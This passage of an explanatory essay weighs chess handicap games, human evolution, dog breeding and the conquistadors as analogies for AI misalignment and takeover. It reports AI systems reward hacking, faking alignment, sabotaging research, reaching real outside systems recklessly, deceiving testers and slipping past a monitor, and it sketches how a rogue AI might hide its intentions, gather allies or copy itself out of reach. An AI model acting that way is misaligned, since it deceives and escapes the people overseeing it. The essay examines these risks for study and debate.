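These results count strongly against the forecast about AlphaZero, at least for fast games. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, by the end of 2025 a human needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes) against Leela without its queen. That is hundreds of rating points above the forecast of 1,500. A group of players on Lichess, the website that hosts these games, most of them rated at least 2,200, describe their disbelief at losing game after game with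 an extra queen.

The results also depend heavily on how much time the human has. Liang lost six of his ten fastest games but none of the four slower games in the same match, winning one and drawing three. Benjamin, whose rating is far lower than Caruana's, beat Leela with an hour on his clock, whereas Caruana had three minutes and lost heavily. Leela spent only about a second on each move against Benjamin. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,321 in the Jerusalem tournament, about 600 points below its 2,909 in blitz games at the same odds.

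The Jerusalem report estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would be evenly matched with a top engine at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. If those estimates are right, the Elo formula gives a 2,800-rated player an expected score of about 91% with an extra rook. A machine far better than any human at normal chess would usually lose a long game to the best humans if it started without one of its rooks. So titotal's conclusion still holds, although his figures are little help in working out how large the material advantage has to be.

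Starting with extra material did not guarantee a win, either. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem scored at least 97% for accuracy, a measure of how closely a player's moves match an engine's choices, and some players lost with accuracy above 90%. Leela gradually recovered the missing material by complicating the position until its opponents made mistakes. In a later challenge with higher odds, Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights, and several grandmasters still failed to come out ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only one player who did, Jeffery Xiong, who won 20 to 14.

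Kaufman, quoted by titotal, has also observed that an extra piece is worth less to a weaker player. He estimates that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an International Master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away. The same might hold outside chess. Armies, money and control of the electricity supply would help people against an AI only if they understood what it was doing well enough to use them.

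Nobody can say whether humanity's present advantage over a rogue AI is worth a knight, three queens or the whole board, and titotal admits that his experiment reveals very little about this. An AI could also gain resources in ways that chess doesn't allow, such as by earning money or persuading people to help it. On the other hand, Leela needed special training to beat strong grandmasters at knight odds, even though it was already superhuman at ordinary chess. An AI taking on humanity from a position of weakness would never have practised doing so against real opponents.

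### Borrowing the machine

Lee also objects that a person can easily avoid humiliation by a chess engine by running a copy of the same engine and playing the moves it recommends. He reckons this gives the person about an even chance. People could likewise ask other AI models for help against a rogue one, so he thinks the question is whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

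Chess players have tried cooperating with engines. In 1998, a year after losing 3.5–2.5 to IBM's Deep Blue as world champion, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the human player.

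Optimists cite that result as evidence that people with machines will beat machines alone. Pessimists point out that engines then improved until a human partner had little to add. A person who overrules a modern engine is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think about a move, almost every game now ends in a draw. Human help remained useful for years after Deep Blue's victory, but we can't infer from this how long it would remain useful in other fields, where AI may improve much faster.

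The end of these teams does not refute Lee, because his plan doesn't require the human to add anything, only that the second machine be nearly as good as the first. Under the Elo formula, an adviser rated 100 points below the best engine would be expected to score 36% against it, and one 800 points below only 1%. Lee expects small gaps, since he thinks rival companies will match the first superhuman AI within months. Even a somewhat weaker engine can avoid losing most of the time. Stockfish won only 24 of 1,200 games against AlphaZero, but it drew most of the others. A draw would be good enough for humanity if it meant that nobody managed to take over.

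A copy shares the original's blind spots. Two copies of Stockfish would misjudge the same fortress, and neither could warn its user, while Leela, which works differently, saw the draw. Misalignment is the more serious worry. Chess players never have to consider it, because an engine recommends the best moves it can find for whichever side asks. But a copy of an AI that had turned against people might have turned against them too, and its advice would then do more harm than good. Lee answers that developers can already change a model's behaviour through instructions or further training, and he expects that they will still be able to give copies different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligence.

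### Who agreed to play?

Chess has two opponents, and anything good for one is bad for the other. People and AI systems could have some goals in common, and neither group would necessarily act as a single side. People also build the machines and decide what to connect them to and whether to run them. A chess player who could choose the opponent's pieces before every game would have little reason to fear a stronger opponent, as long as he chose carefully.

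However, when a chess player starts without a queen, the opponent can see the handicap from the first move. An AI that hid its intentions could gather money, computers and human helpers before anybody treated it as an opponent, and by then it might no longer lack resources. Both titotal's hope of stopping a rogue AI with missiles and Lee's point about its lack of resources depend on people noticing the threat in time.

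Chess supports the claim that people should expect to lose a contest with a far more capable AI, even if nobody can predict how, if they have neither a large enough advantage in resources nor a trustworthy machine of similar strength. Whether such a contest would ever occur depends largely on the AI's goals, whereas the rules of chess give the players opposing goals.

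## Does human evolution show that trained AI systems will want the wrong things?

Developers can't give an AI its goals as a set of written rules, so they have to instil them through training. Some people expect this to fail, by analogy with human evolution. The analogy is the best-known argument that a superintelligence would be misaligned.

### From genes to sweeteners

Natural selection makes genes more common if they lead to more copies of themselves. Biologists measure an organism's success at spreading its genes by its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts copies spread through relatives as well as through its own children. AI training is loosely similar. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and developers use a procedure called gradient descent to nudge each weight in the direction that would have improved the model's score. Both processes favor changes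 that raise a measure of success, but neither writes a goal directly into the organism or model.

The argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies.
2. Among our ancestors, people who craved sweet food, sex and status tended to leave more copies.
3. Humans therefore came to want sweetness, sex and status, and hardly anybody wants copies of their genes for their own sake.
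4. Once people could reshape their surroundings, they found ways to get what they wanted without the result that selection had favoured. They invented contraception, and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.
5. AI training likewise favours whatever scores well, so an AI may come to want things that merely went along with high scores.
6. Once it has more options, it may get those things in ways its makers never intended.

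Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes a more modest argument, that alignment doesn't happen by default because the only process known to have created general intelligence produced creatures with aims of their own. One case can't support a much stronger conclusion. Other animals mostly still do what spreads their genes, so a critic could cite millions of species as counterexamples. Defenders can answer that humans are the right comparison for a superintelligence because only humans became clever enough to find alternatives to spreading their genes, but the argument then rests on a single species.

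Some people doubt that humans are a failure by this standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues from results. Intelligence has enormously increased the number of humans, and if clever species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of some that died out. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* looks at desires instead, and asks whether you would give up your enjoyment of everything you see if doing so increased your genetic fitness. If you hesitate, you are probably not deciding by counting descendants. Both can be right, because people can spread their genes successfully without that being their goal. But the good results are only partly reassuring. Humans spread their genes very successfully for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone invented the contraceptive pill, and an AI might similarly serve its makers well for as long as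 it had no better way to get what it wanted.

Contraception is a better example than the calorie-free sweetener sucralose of people departing from what selection favoured, because it prevents reproduction directly. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by someone with a background in social science and national security, points out that selection ultimately favoured reproduction, not eating calories. Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth can lead to obesity, which harms fertility, so sucralose may bring people closer to what selection favoured.

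The reviewer also notes that people's desire for sucralose is limited, and that they don't kill dolphins to make more of it. Human desires also compete with one another. The reviewer would happily kill every mosquito in the back yard but doesn't spray, because that would kill the butterflies and fireflies too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many preferences will probably be open-ended, so it could always use a little more matter and energy. Humans have open-ended desires too, and these haven't led the reviewer to kill the mosquitoes, though many other species have fared worse. So even if evolution shows that an AI would have unintended goals, showing that those goals would leave no room for people takes a further argument.

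### A separate claim about sudden leaps

People also use evolution to argue about how quickly AI capabilities will grow. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years, and then humans built cities and spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Soares expects something similar in AI and calls it the "sharp left turn". *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes a passage in which he connects this to the claim about goals, writing that as an AI's "capabilities leap forward, its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow".

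The two claims are independent. An AI could have bad goals but improve slowly enough for people to notice and correct them, or it could improve suddenly and keep good goals. Combining the claims makes the argument so pessimistic, because a sudden leap would leave no time to learn from weaker systems.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the claim about leaps in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay that later won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture let parents pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could build on the last.

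Pope estimates how much difference this made. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes only one update per generation. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture gets about 126,000 updates in the same time, which Pope rounds to an advance about 100,000 times faster than that of genes. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how to compare one change in a brain with one generation of selection, although Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. The fraction is also a guess, but if it were a thousand times smaller, culture would still advance more than 100 times faster.

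Pope argues that the leap happened because learning within lifetimes involved billions of times more optimisation than genetic change did, and nearly all of that learning was then lost. AI developers, by contrast, use most of their computing power on one large training run, and the model keeps what it learns. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would help only a little. Pope says that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, with a reward that includes no human goals, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

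He illustrates this with a fictional car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other manufacturers investigate and discover that insane space clowns run the company and have used landmines as hubcaps. The explosions tell the other manufacturers almost nothing about the safety of their own cars. They may still have to worry about fuel tanks, but those catch fire for different reasons.

The story is persuasive only if we understand the human leap as well as we understand landmines, and one critic argues that we don't understand what happened with culture nearly that well. Animals already had other ways to pass things on, including imitation and parental teaching. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which seems to offer plenty of capacity for copying. If passing on knowledge was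 so valuable and monkeys already had the capacity for it, it is odd that nothing dramatic happened earlier.

This critic suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas competed and people stumbled on fire, language and trade. The critic gives an extreme example in which an ancestor who repeated one particular string of 128 bits would gain a magical advantage. The leap would then come from finding the right string, not from passing on more information. If AI systems could stumble on something similar, a sudden leap would be possible even though they waste little of what they learn. A commenter replies in Pope's defense that imitation carries far less than speech and doesn't convey why something works. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which change came first or mattered most.

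The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that people would surely find AI less alarming if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, so the actual history must be some evidence. He also says that if a company had built the world's best cars with landmines for hubcaps, that would be evidence about whether companies notice obvious dangers.

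Zvi is right that evidence needn't come from an identical mechanism, but he doesn't show how much weight the history deserves. If Pope has identified the cause correctly and it is absent from AI, the history deserves very little. If the cause is still unknown, the human leap remains one example of a sudden gain in ability, and nobody can say how closely AI resembles it.

Pope does think AI could take off quickly in other ways. AIs might speed up their own improvement by contributing to AI research, or deliberately gather new data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to test along the way. Zvi thinks both closely resemble culture, and that a transition lasting a few years would be sharp enough. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would be far more useful here than more argument about human evolution.

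### Were modern humans trained on the savannah?

Pope also rejects the usual description, in which evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another, where they began to misbehave. A modern person's brain learns in the modern world from birth, so it acquires its tastes and habits among supermarkets and contraceptives rather than on the savannah. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs on different data than like one trained system that changed when its surroundings did.

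If Pope is right, contraception isn't evidence that a finished AI model will behave differently once it is deployed. This does little to reassure Zvi, because developers will also train new systems on new data with new methods. He asks why we should expect the next system to turn out well if behaviour depends so heavily on the details of training.

Part of the comparison holds despite Pope's objection. Genes gave people rewards for things that used to go along with genetic fitness, such as sweetness and sex, rather than for fitness itself. Similarly, developers can't directly reward honesty or real helpfulness, so they reward things they can measure, such as a passed test or a high rating from a person, and hope that this also makes the system honest and helpful.

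### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

MacAskill accepted in 2025 that evolution shows a system won't automatically do what it was trained to do in unfamiliar situations. But he thinks evolution is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because developers are trying to make AI behave well in new environments, whereas nobody was trying to make humans pursue genetic fitness in them.

Developers also have tools that natural selection lacked. They can test a model in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout training, whereas natural selection chose among random sets of genes. They can partly understand how a model works by looking inside it. They can also train against a general desire for power, which natural selection often favoured.

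The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replies that MacAskill has misread the book's argument. In Gillen's reconstruction, the book uses evolution and some examples from AI to support only its first step, which is that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book then adds that some of the complications are hard to find and hard to fix, and that some may appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, corrected its own thinking or built other AIs. The book needs these additional claims to conclude that nobody should try to build a superintelligence with anything like present knowledge.

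Another participant in the discussion thinks this reading makes the book more precise than it is. They argue that a popular book that discusses training should explain what happens when developers inspect the results and make adjustments, and they didn't remember this one doing so. Gillen's version is still the stronger argument, and it needs much less support from evolution. The analogy supports the claim that training can have surprising results, but we can't use it to predict whether engineers will find and fix them, because evolution had no engineers. MacAskill's list of tools is then a reply to the later premises, and its strength depends on how well the tools work.

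A commenter in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers can't test an AI in the environments that matter most. Nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world to see whether it would, and a fake opportunity has to fool the AI. Another critic of MacAskill compares gradual tests to giving a rebellious general one battalion at a time, since a clever rebel would wait. MacAskill asks in reply how anyone can be so confident that all present work, including AI-assisted work, will be insufficient. The gap in testing makes the probability of catastrophe uncertain, which is different from making it close to 1.

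AI models also learn from human writing. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that natural selection couldn't have made people desire genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, however, pick up concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so later training can build on them. This doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt those values, since it can understand honesty without caring about it.

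Carlsmith also questions how exact an AI's goals have to be. Small errors could be disastrous if a superintelligence will reshape the whole future to fit its preferences, but developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if its motives are somewhat strange. He compares such an AI to image-recognition systems, which are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no human would. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people, and wants to avoid having to do so for long.

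### Dogs and children

Selective breeding may be a better comparison if the problem with natural selection is that nobody directed it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeders, like AI developers, choose which behaviour to reward and in which environments. People bred wolves into dogs partly for their behaviour towards humans. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

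Gradient descent gives developers finer control than breeders have. A breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight after every example. But dogs never became more powerful than their breeders. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs, despite their real affection, replace humanity with owners who play with them more.

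Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, has also called natural selection a relatively weak analogy and animal breeding a better one. He thought that if the friendliest and smartest humans carefully bred other humans to be friendly and easy to correct, the results would probably be good across the present range of human behaviour. The process might break down, he thought, only at a level far beyond current human abilities. This is a thought experiment, so it can't provide a success rate, but animal breeding shows that deliberate selection can produce roughly the intended temperament.

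*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, also contrasts domestication with natural selection. It accepts that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. On this view, natural selection would be a good analogy for AIs that escape human control but a poor one for AIs in training.

Pope prefers a comparison with learning within a human lifetime. A child's brain, like an AI model, changes in small steps as it learns to predict the world and responds to rewards. Most children learn to care about some of what their parents care about. But parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, and bullying or cheating can feel good to a child whatever the parents do. Developers can choose an AI's rewards, so in this respect it is more like a dog than a child. A child also starts with a brain that evolution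 has prepared for living with other people, and an AI does not.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Observing AI systems can now provide some of the evidence that people once sought from these analogies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a small example from a computer game. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It had picked up something that went along with success in training, much as humans evolved a taste for sweetness.

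Reward hacking is a common problem in larger models. The AI gets a high score without doing what the task was for, such as by tricking the test that checks its code. This can affect its behavior far beyond the original task. Zvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage research, though nobody had trained it to do these things.

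This fits Gillen's first step well, since training in one narrow skill changed the model's behaviour in ways that surprised the researchers. Surprisingly, when they described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So a link between training and behaviour can be hard to predict but easy to change once found. The researchers chose tasks on which cheating was possible, so the experiment shows that such training can cause wider misbehaviour, but not how often ordinary training does.

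In September 2026, Anthropic assessed more serious behaviour from outside the laboratory. In four incidents, its models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to conceal what had happened. In some cases the models tried to stop.

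The assessment partly supports the premise that such faults are hard to find. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed anything so severe, and its investigators couldn't identify a single root cause. One monitoring system would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning described the setting as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as harmless.

The evidence about fixing faults is more encouraging. Anthropic reduced the biased reasoning by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it only for accepting that they were impossible. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulation of the worst incident, the released model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are still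 high, although the test deliberately provoked bad behaviour and the models may have recognised the simulation.

Anthropic had left early versions of those exercises out of the model's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made it lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. People who can choose what to select for may still choose badly, as they did when they bred dogs for flat faces that make it hard for them to breathe.

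*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents. But Carlsmith warns against counting only the bad cases. If a model's strange behaviour in new situations is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in new situations is evidence that it is easier. He had seen no clear case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. The models mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task, play a role or follow a recognisable value such as helpfulness. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems but showed no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

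### Christiano's warning

Christiano doubted the evolution analogy but is still very worried. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover, he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

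Christiano's reason for expecting misalignment comes directly from AI training. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his argument that training gives models an incentive to get high scores rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His example was an incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model hid what it had done and deceived people who stood in its way. Anthropic's assessment covered four other incidents, so the finding of no concealment doesn't apply to this one.

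This argument doesn't depend on evolution, because researchers have observed the mechanism in AI systems. But for a future AI to go from cheating on tasks to taking over the world, it would need much greater abilities, and its tendency to game scores would have to survive developers' attempts to remove it and develop into a willingness to seize control. Christiano thinks that better grading and fewer opportunities to cheat will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. His figures also depend on his judgements about all of this, so evidence of reward hacking alone can't justify them.

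The same observations bear differently on each analogy:

| Comparison | What recent findings fit | What they don't test |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, as a claim about goals | Models pursue high scores in unintended ways, and narrow training can change behaviour widely | Whether strange, lasting goals appear once an AI has far more power |
| Natural selection, as a claim about leaps | None of the incidents bears on this | Whether abilities will suddenly outrun safety methods |
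| Selective breeding | Further training can reduce bad behaviour, and developers sometimes select for the wrong things | Whether good behaviour lasts when the animal is cleverer than the breeder |
| Learning within a lifetime | Models learn human concepts and often behave well in new situations | Whether learned values survive great power |

The analogy with human learning within a lifetime fits one of these findings badly. Anthropic's model developed a range of malicious aims after learning to cheat at one task, which people rarely do.

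Reward hacking does little to show which comparison is best, because we would expect some of it under all of them: dogs learn to beg, and children copy each other's homework. An AI that pursued a strange goal of its own across many different tasks would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares' version. Nobody had clearly observed such an AI in these studies, but this is only weak evidence against their version, because they expect the most dangerous goals to become visible when an AI has options that today's systems lack.

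## Does the history of stronger groups displacing weaker ones apply to AI?

An AI with bad goals could do little harm without the power to act on them, so the case for catastrophe also depends on its third step, that AI could overpower humanity. Chess is a poor guide to this because the players start with equal resources. In history, some groups have won despite starting with much less. Humans were once an unremarkable kind of ape, and the Aztec capital fell two years after a few hundred Spaniards landed in Mexico. But some very able groups never took over, including large companies and the scientists of the Second World War.

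### What happened to the apes

Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Russell's question, which is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, makes a similar comparison, which he calls the "second species" argument:

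1. Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, so they control the world more than any other species does.
2. AIs will eventually be better than humans at the tasks by which humans keep that control.
3. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" and lose its ability to create a worthwhile future.

Gorillas have lost control of their future without dying out. Their fate has depended on what people wanted, which at first was farmland and meat. Because people later decided to protect them, there are now more than a thousand mountain gorillas, several times as many as in the 1980s. So even if AI came to dominate humans as humans dominate gorillas, we couldn't tell from the comparison whether it would let us live. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom also mentioned the Neanderthals, who did die out, but researchers still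 disagree about the role intelligence played in their extinction.

Intelligence alone doesn't explain what happened to the gorillas either. For nearly all of our species' history of about 300,000 years, gorillas had little to fear from us. The danger came when there were many more people, with guns, roads and farms. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that human power comes mainly from sharing and accumulating discoveries. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from the intelligence of many other people.

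AIs can read much of what people have written down, and Grace guesses they would be better than people at absorbing it and at working together. But their power would then depend partly on whether people employed them, paid them or gave them legal rights. She also doesn't expect one AI somewhat smarter than a person to build better weapons than a hundred thousand people can build together.

Other animals don't show that intelligence generally leads to dominance. Grace points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Defenders can reply that intelligence brings control only to a species that can also talk, plan and make complex tools. Humans are the only living species that does all of these well, so the argument rests on a single case, as the argument from evolution did. Ngo adds that humans needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Of the four premises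 in his full argument, he is least confident that AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own.

Carlsmith finds the comparison useful when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, although he calls it "very far from airtight logic". He sometimes says, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." But chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out, whereas developers can shape AI systems through training.

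### Five hundred men and an empire

In March 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, published an essay called *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explained that he was arguing against a simple picture of conflict, in which an AI that began with few resources would need godlike technology to defeat everyone else. The essay gives these figures:

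| Leader and target | European force | Time taken | Disease and disorder | Local allies | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec empire | about 500 on landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 1519–1521 | smallpox before the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs |
| Francisco Pizarro, Inca empire | 168 | seized the emperor soon after arriving in 1532; full control by 1572 | plague and civil war | some Inca generals | much the same as Cortés |
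| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports | usually about 1,000 | 1506–1513 | neither | crucial to his success | somewhat better ships, armour and cannons, but sometimes fewer cannons than the enemy |

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that these cases don't prove anything about AI. He concludes only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly without an overwhelming advantage, and that a takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think.

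Historians would dispute that the force was small. The archaeologist David Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. The people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought the Spaniards at first and then joined them with tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and thinks it misleading even to ask how so few Spaniards beat such large armies. Kokotajlo's own figures support this view, since Spaniards made up about one per cent of the army that attacked the capital and the two sides may have been about equal in size.

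In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. But he gives much of the credit to the conquistadors' cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left.

The historian Matthew Restall thinks much less of Cortés. According to *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (Cañizares-Esguerra, 2019), Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the Aztec capital and planned a notorious massacre on the way. He also sees the final siege as mainly a war between local factions, and Cortés as a mediocrity whose later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors weren't especially cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less of an advantage. That doesn't follow if the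 Tlaxcalans did much of the planning and most of the fighting, because a large local army would then be mostly responsible for the victory, although the Spaniards still ended up ruling.

Scholars also disagree about how much technology mattered. Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that it clearly explains the conquest of Mexico, if we count ships, books and navigation equipment as well as weapons, and that the Aztecs soon recognised this themselves. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that European expansion as a whole before the Industrial Revolution depended less on military innovation than on local allies and, above all, on Europeans' deference to powerful states.

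Disease makes it even harder to tell how much the conquerors' skill mattered. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo thinks disease mattered mainly because it caused chaos, and that the Spaniards would have been hugely outnumbered with or without it. He estimates that the Aztec capital had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with. Even if nine in ten of the Aztec troops had died, the survivors would have outnumbered the landing party by a hundred to one. But a state that loses most of its people also loses commanders and harvests, so its power may fall much further than its population.

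Afonso matters so much to Kokotajlo's argument because he had no help from disease, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires. According to RealClearHistory's *Historically Speaking, Did the West Really Win?* (2019), Sharman argues that outside the Americas, Europeans held at most some coastal ports until well into the 18th century, often only because the local ruler tolerated them. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

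### Which advantages would an AI share?

The smallpox epidemics that helped the Spaniards in Mexico were accidental. An AI would be immune to such a disease, but it would have to wait for an epidemic or cause one. It might invent better technology, although it would need factories to make anything physical. Kokotajlo suggests that better software might be enough, for example to pilot military drones or produce propaganda. An AI trained on human writing would also know far more about people than Cortés knew about Mexico.

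An AI would have less relevant experience than the conquistadors did, however. Kokotajlo attributes their cunning to practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Kokotajlo can only suggest that an AI's greater intelligence might make up for its lack of practice.

Of the conquerors' advantages, allies are the one an AI could most easily share. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, but the advisers end up in charge. Something similar happened in Mexico. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall portrays Montezuma, the Aztec ruler, as a canny strategist who thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own position. Carballo explains that the Tlaxcalans were used to empires that taxed their subjects but let them run their own affairs, whereas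 Spain was beginning to impose direct control. The Tlaxcalans kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century, but didn't get what they had expected from the alliance. A government that relied on an AI to get ahead of its rivals could make the same mistake.

The Spaniards also had a safe base. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic to stop more from coming. An AI runs on computers in buildings that people own and can enter. It would have no safe base unless it could copy itself to machines that nobody was watching, or persuade someone to protect it.

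### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the cases that suited him. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He also doubts that luck could explain three such victories within thirty years by people from the same small region. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted there would be a similar story from around the same time, and he found Afonso. This tested his idea, but only weakly, because he was looking for another success. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

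European attempts at conquest also failed in other ways. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534, but found after a disastrous crossing of the snowy Andes that another conquistador had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than thirty years. TheCollector's *5 Lesser-Known Conquistadors Who Shaped the New World* recounts that Pedro de Valdivia, the Spanish governor of Chile, died in a Mapuche uprising in 1553. Even Pizarro's first attempts on the Inca empire, in the 1520s, failed, according to the course provider Sophia.

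These failures make conquest look less certain, but they don't show that the defenders usually won. Alvarado lost to the weather and a rival Spaniard, and Pizarro came back. Although many expeditions failed, none of the great American empires survived. Similarly, stopping one rogue AI wouldn't stop the next, although people could learn from the first attempt. The Incas were learning too, capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

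### Why haven't corporations taken over?

If great ability reliably led to control, some powerful organisations should have taken over already. Grace tests the case for AI catastrophe by replacing AI with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals humanity would want. One that cared only about revenue might serve people well for a while and then harm them. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, and they use this ability to gain more money and influence. The reasoning people apply to AI therefore implies that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it. Since hardly anyone expects this, Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

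She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. But if so, she says, the argument about AI needs to mention these differences.

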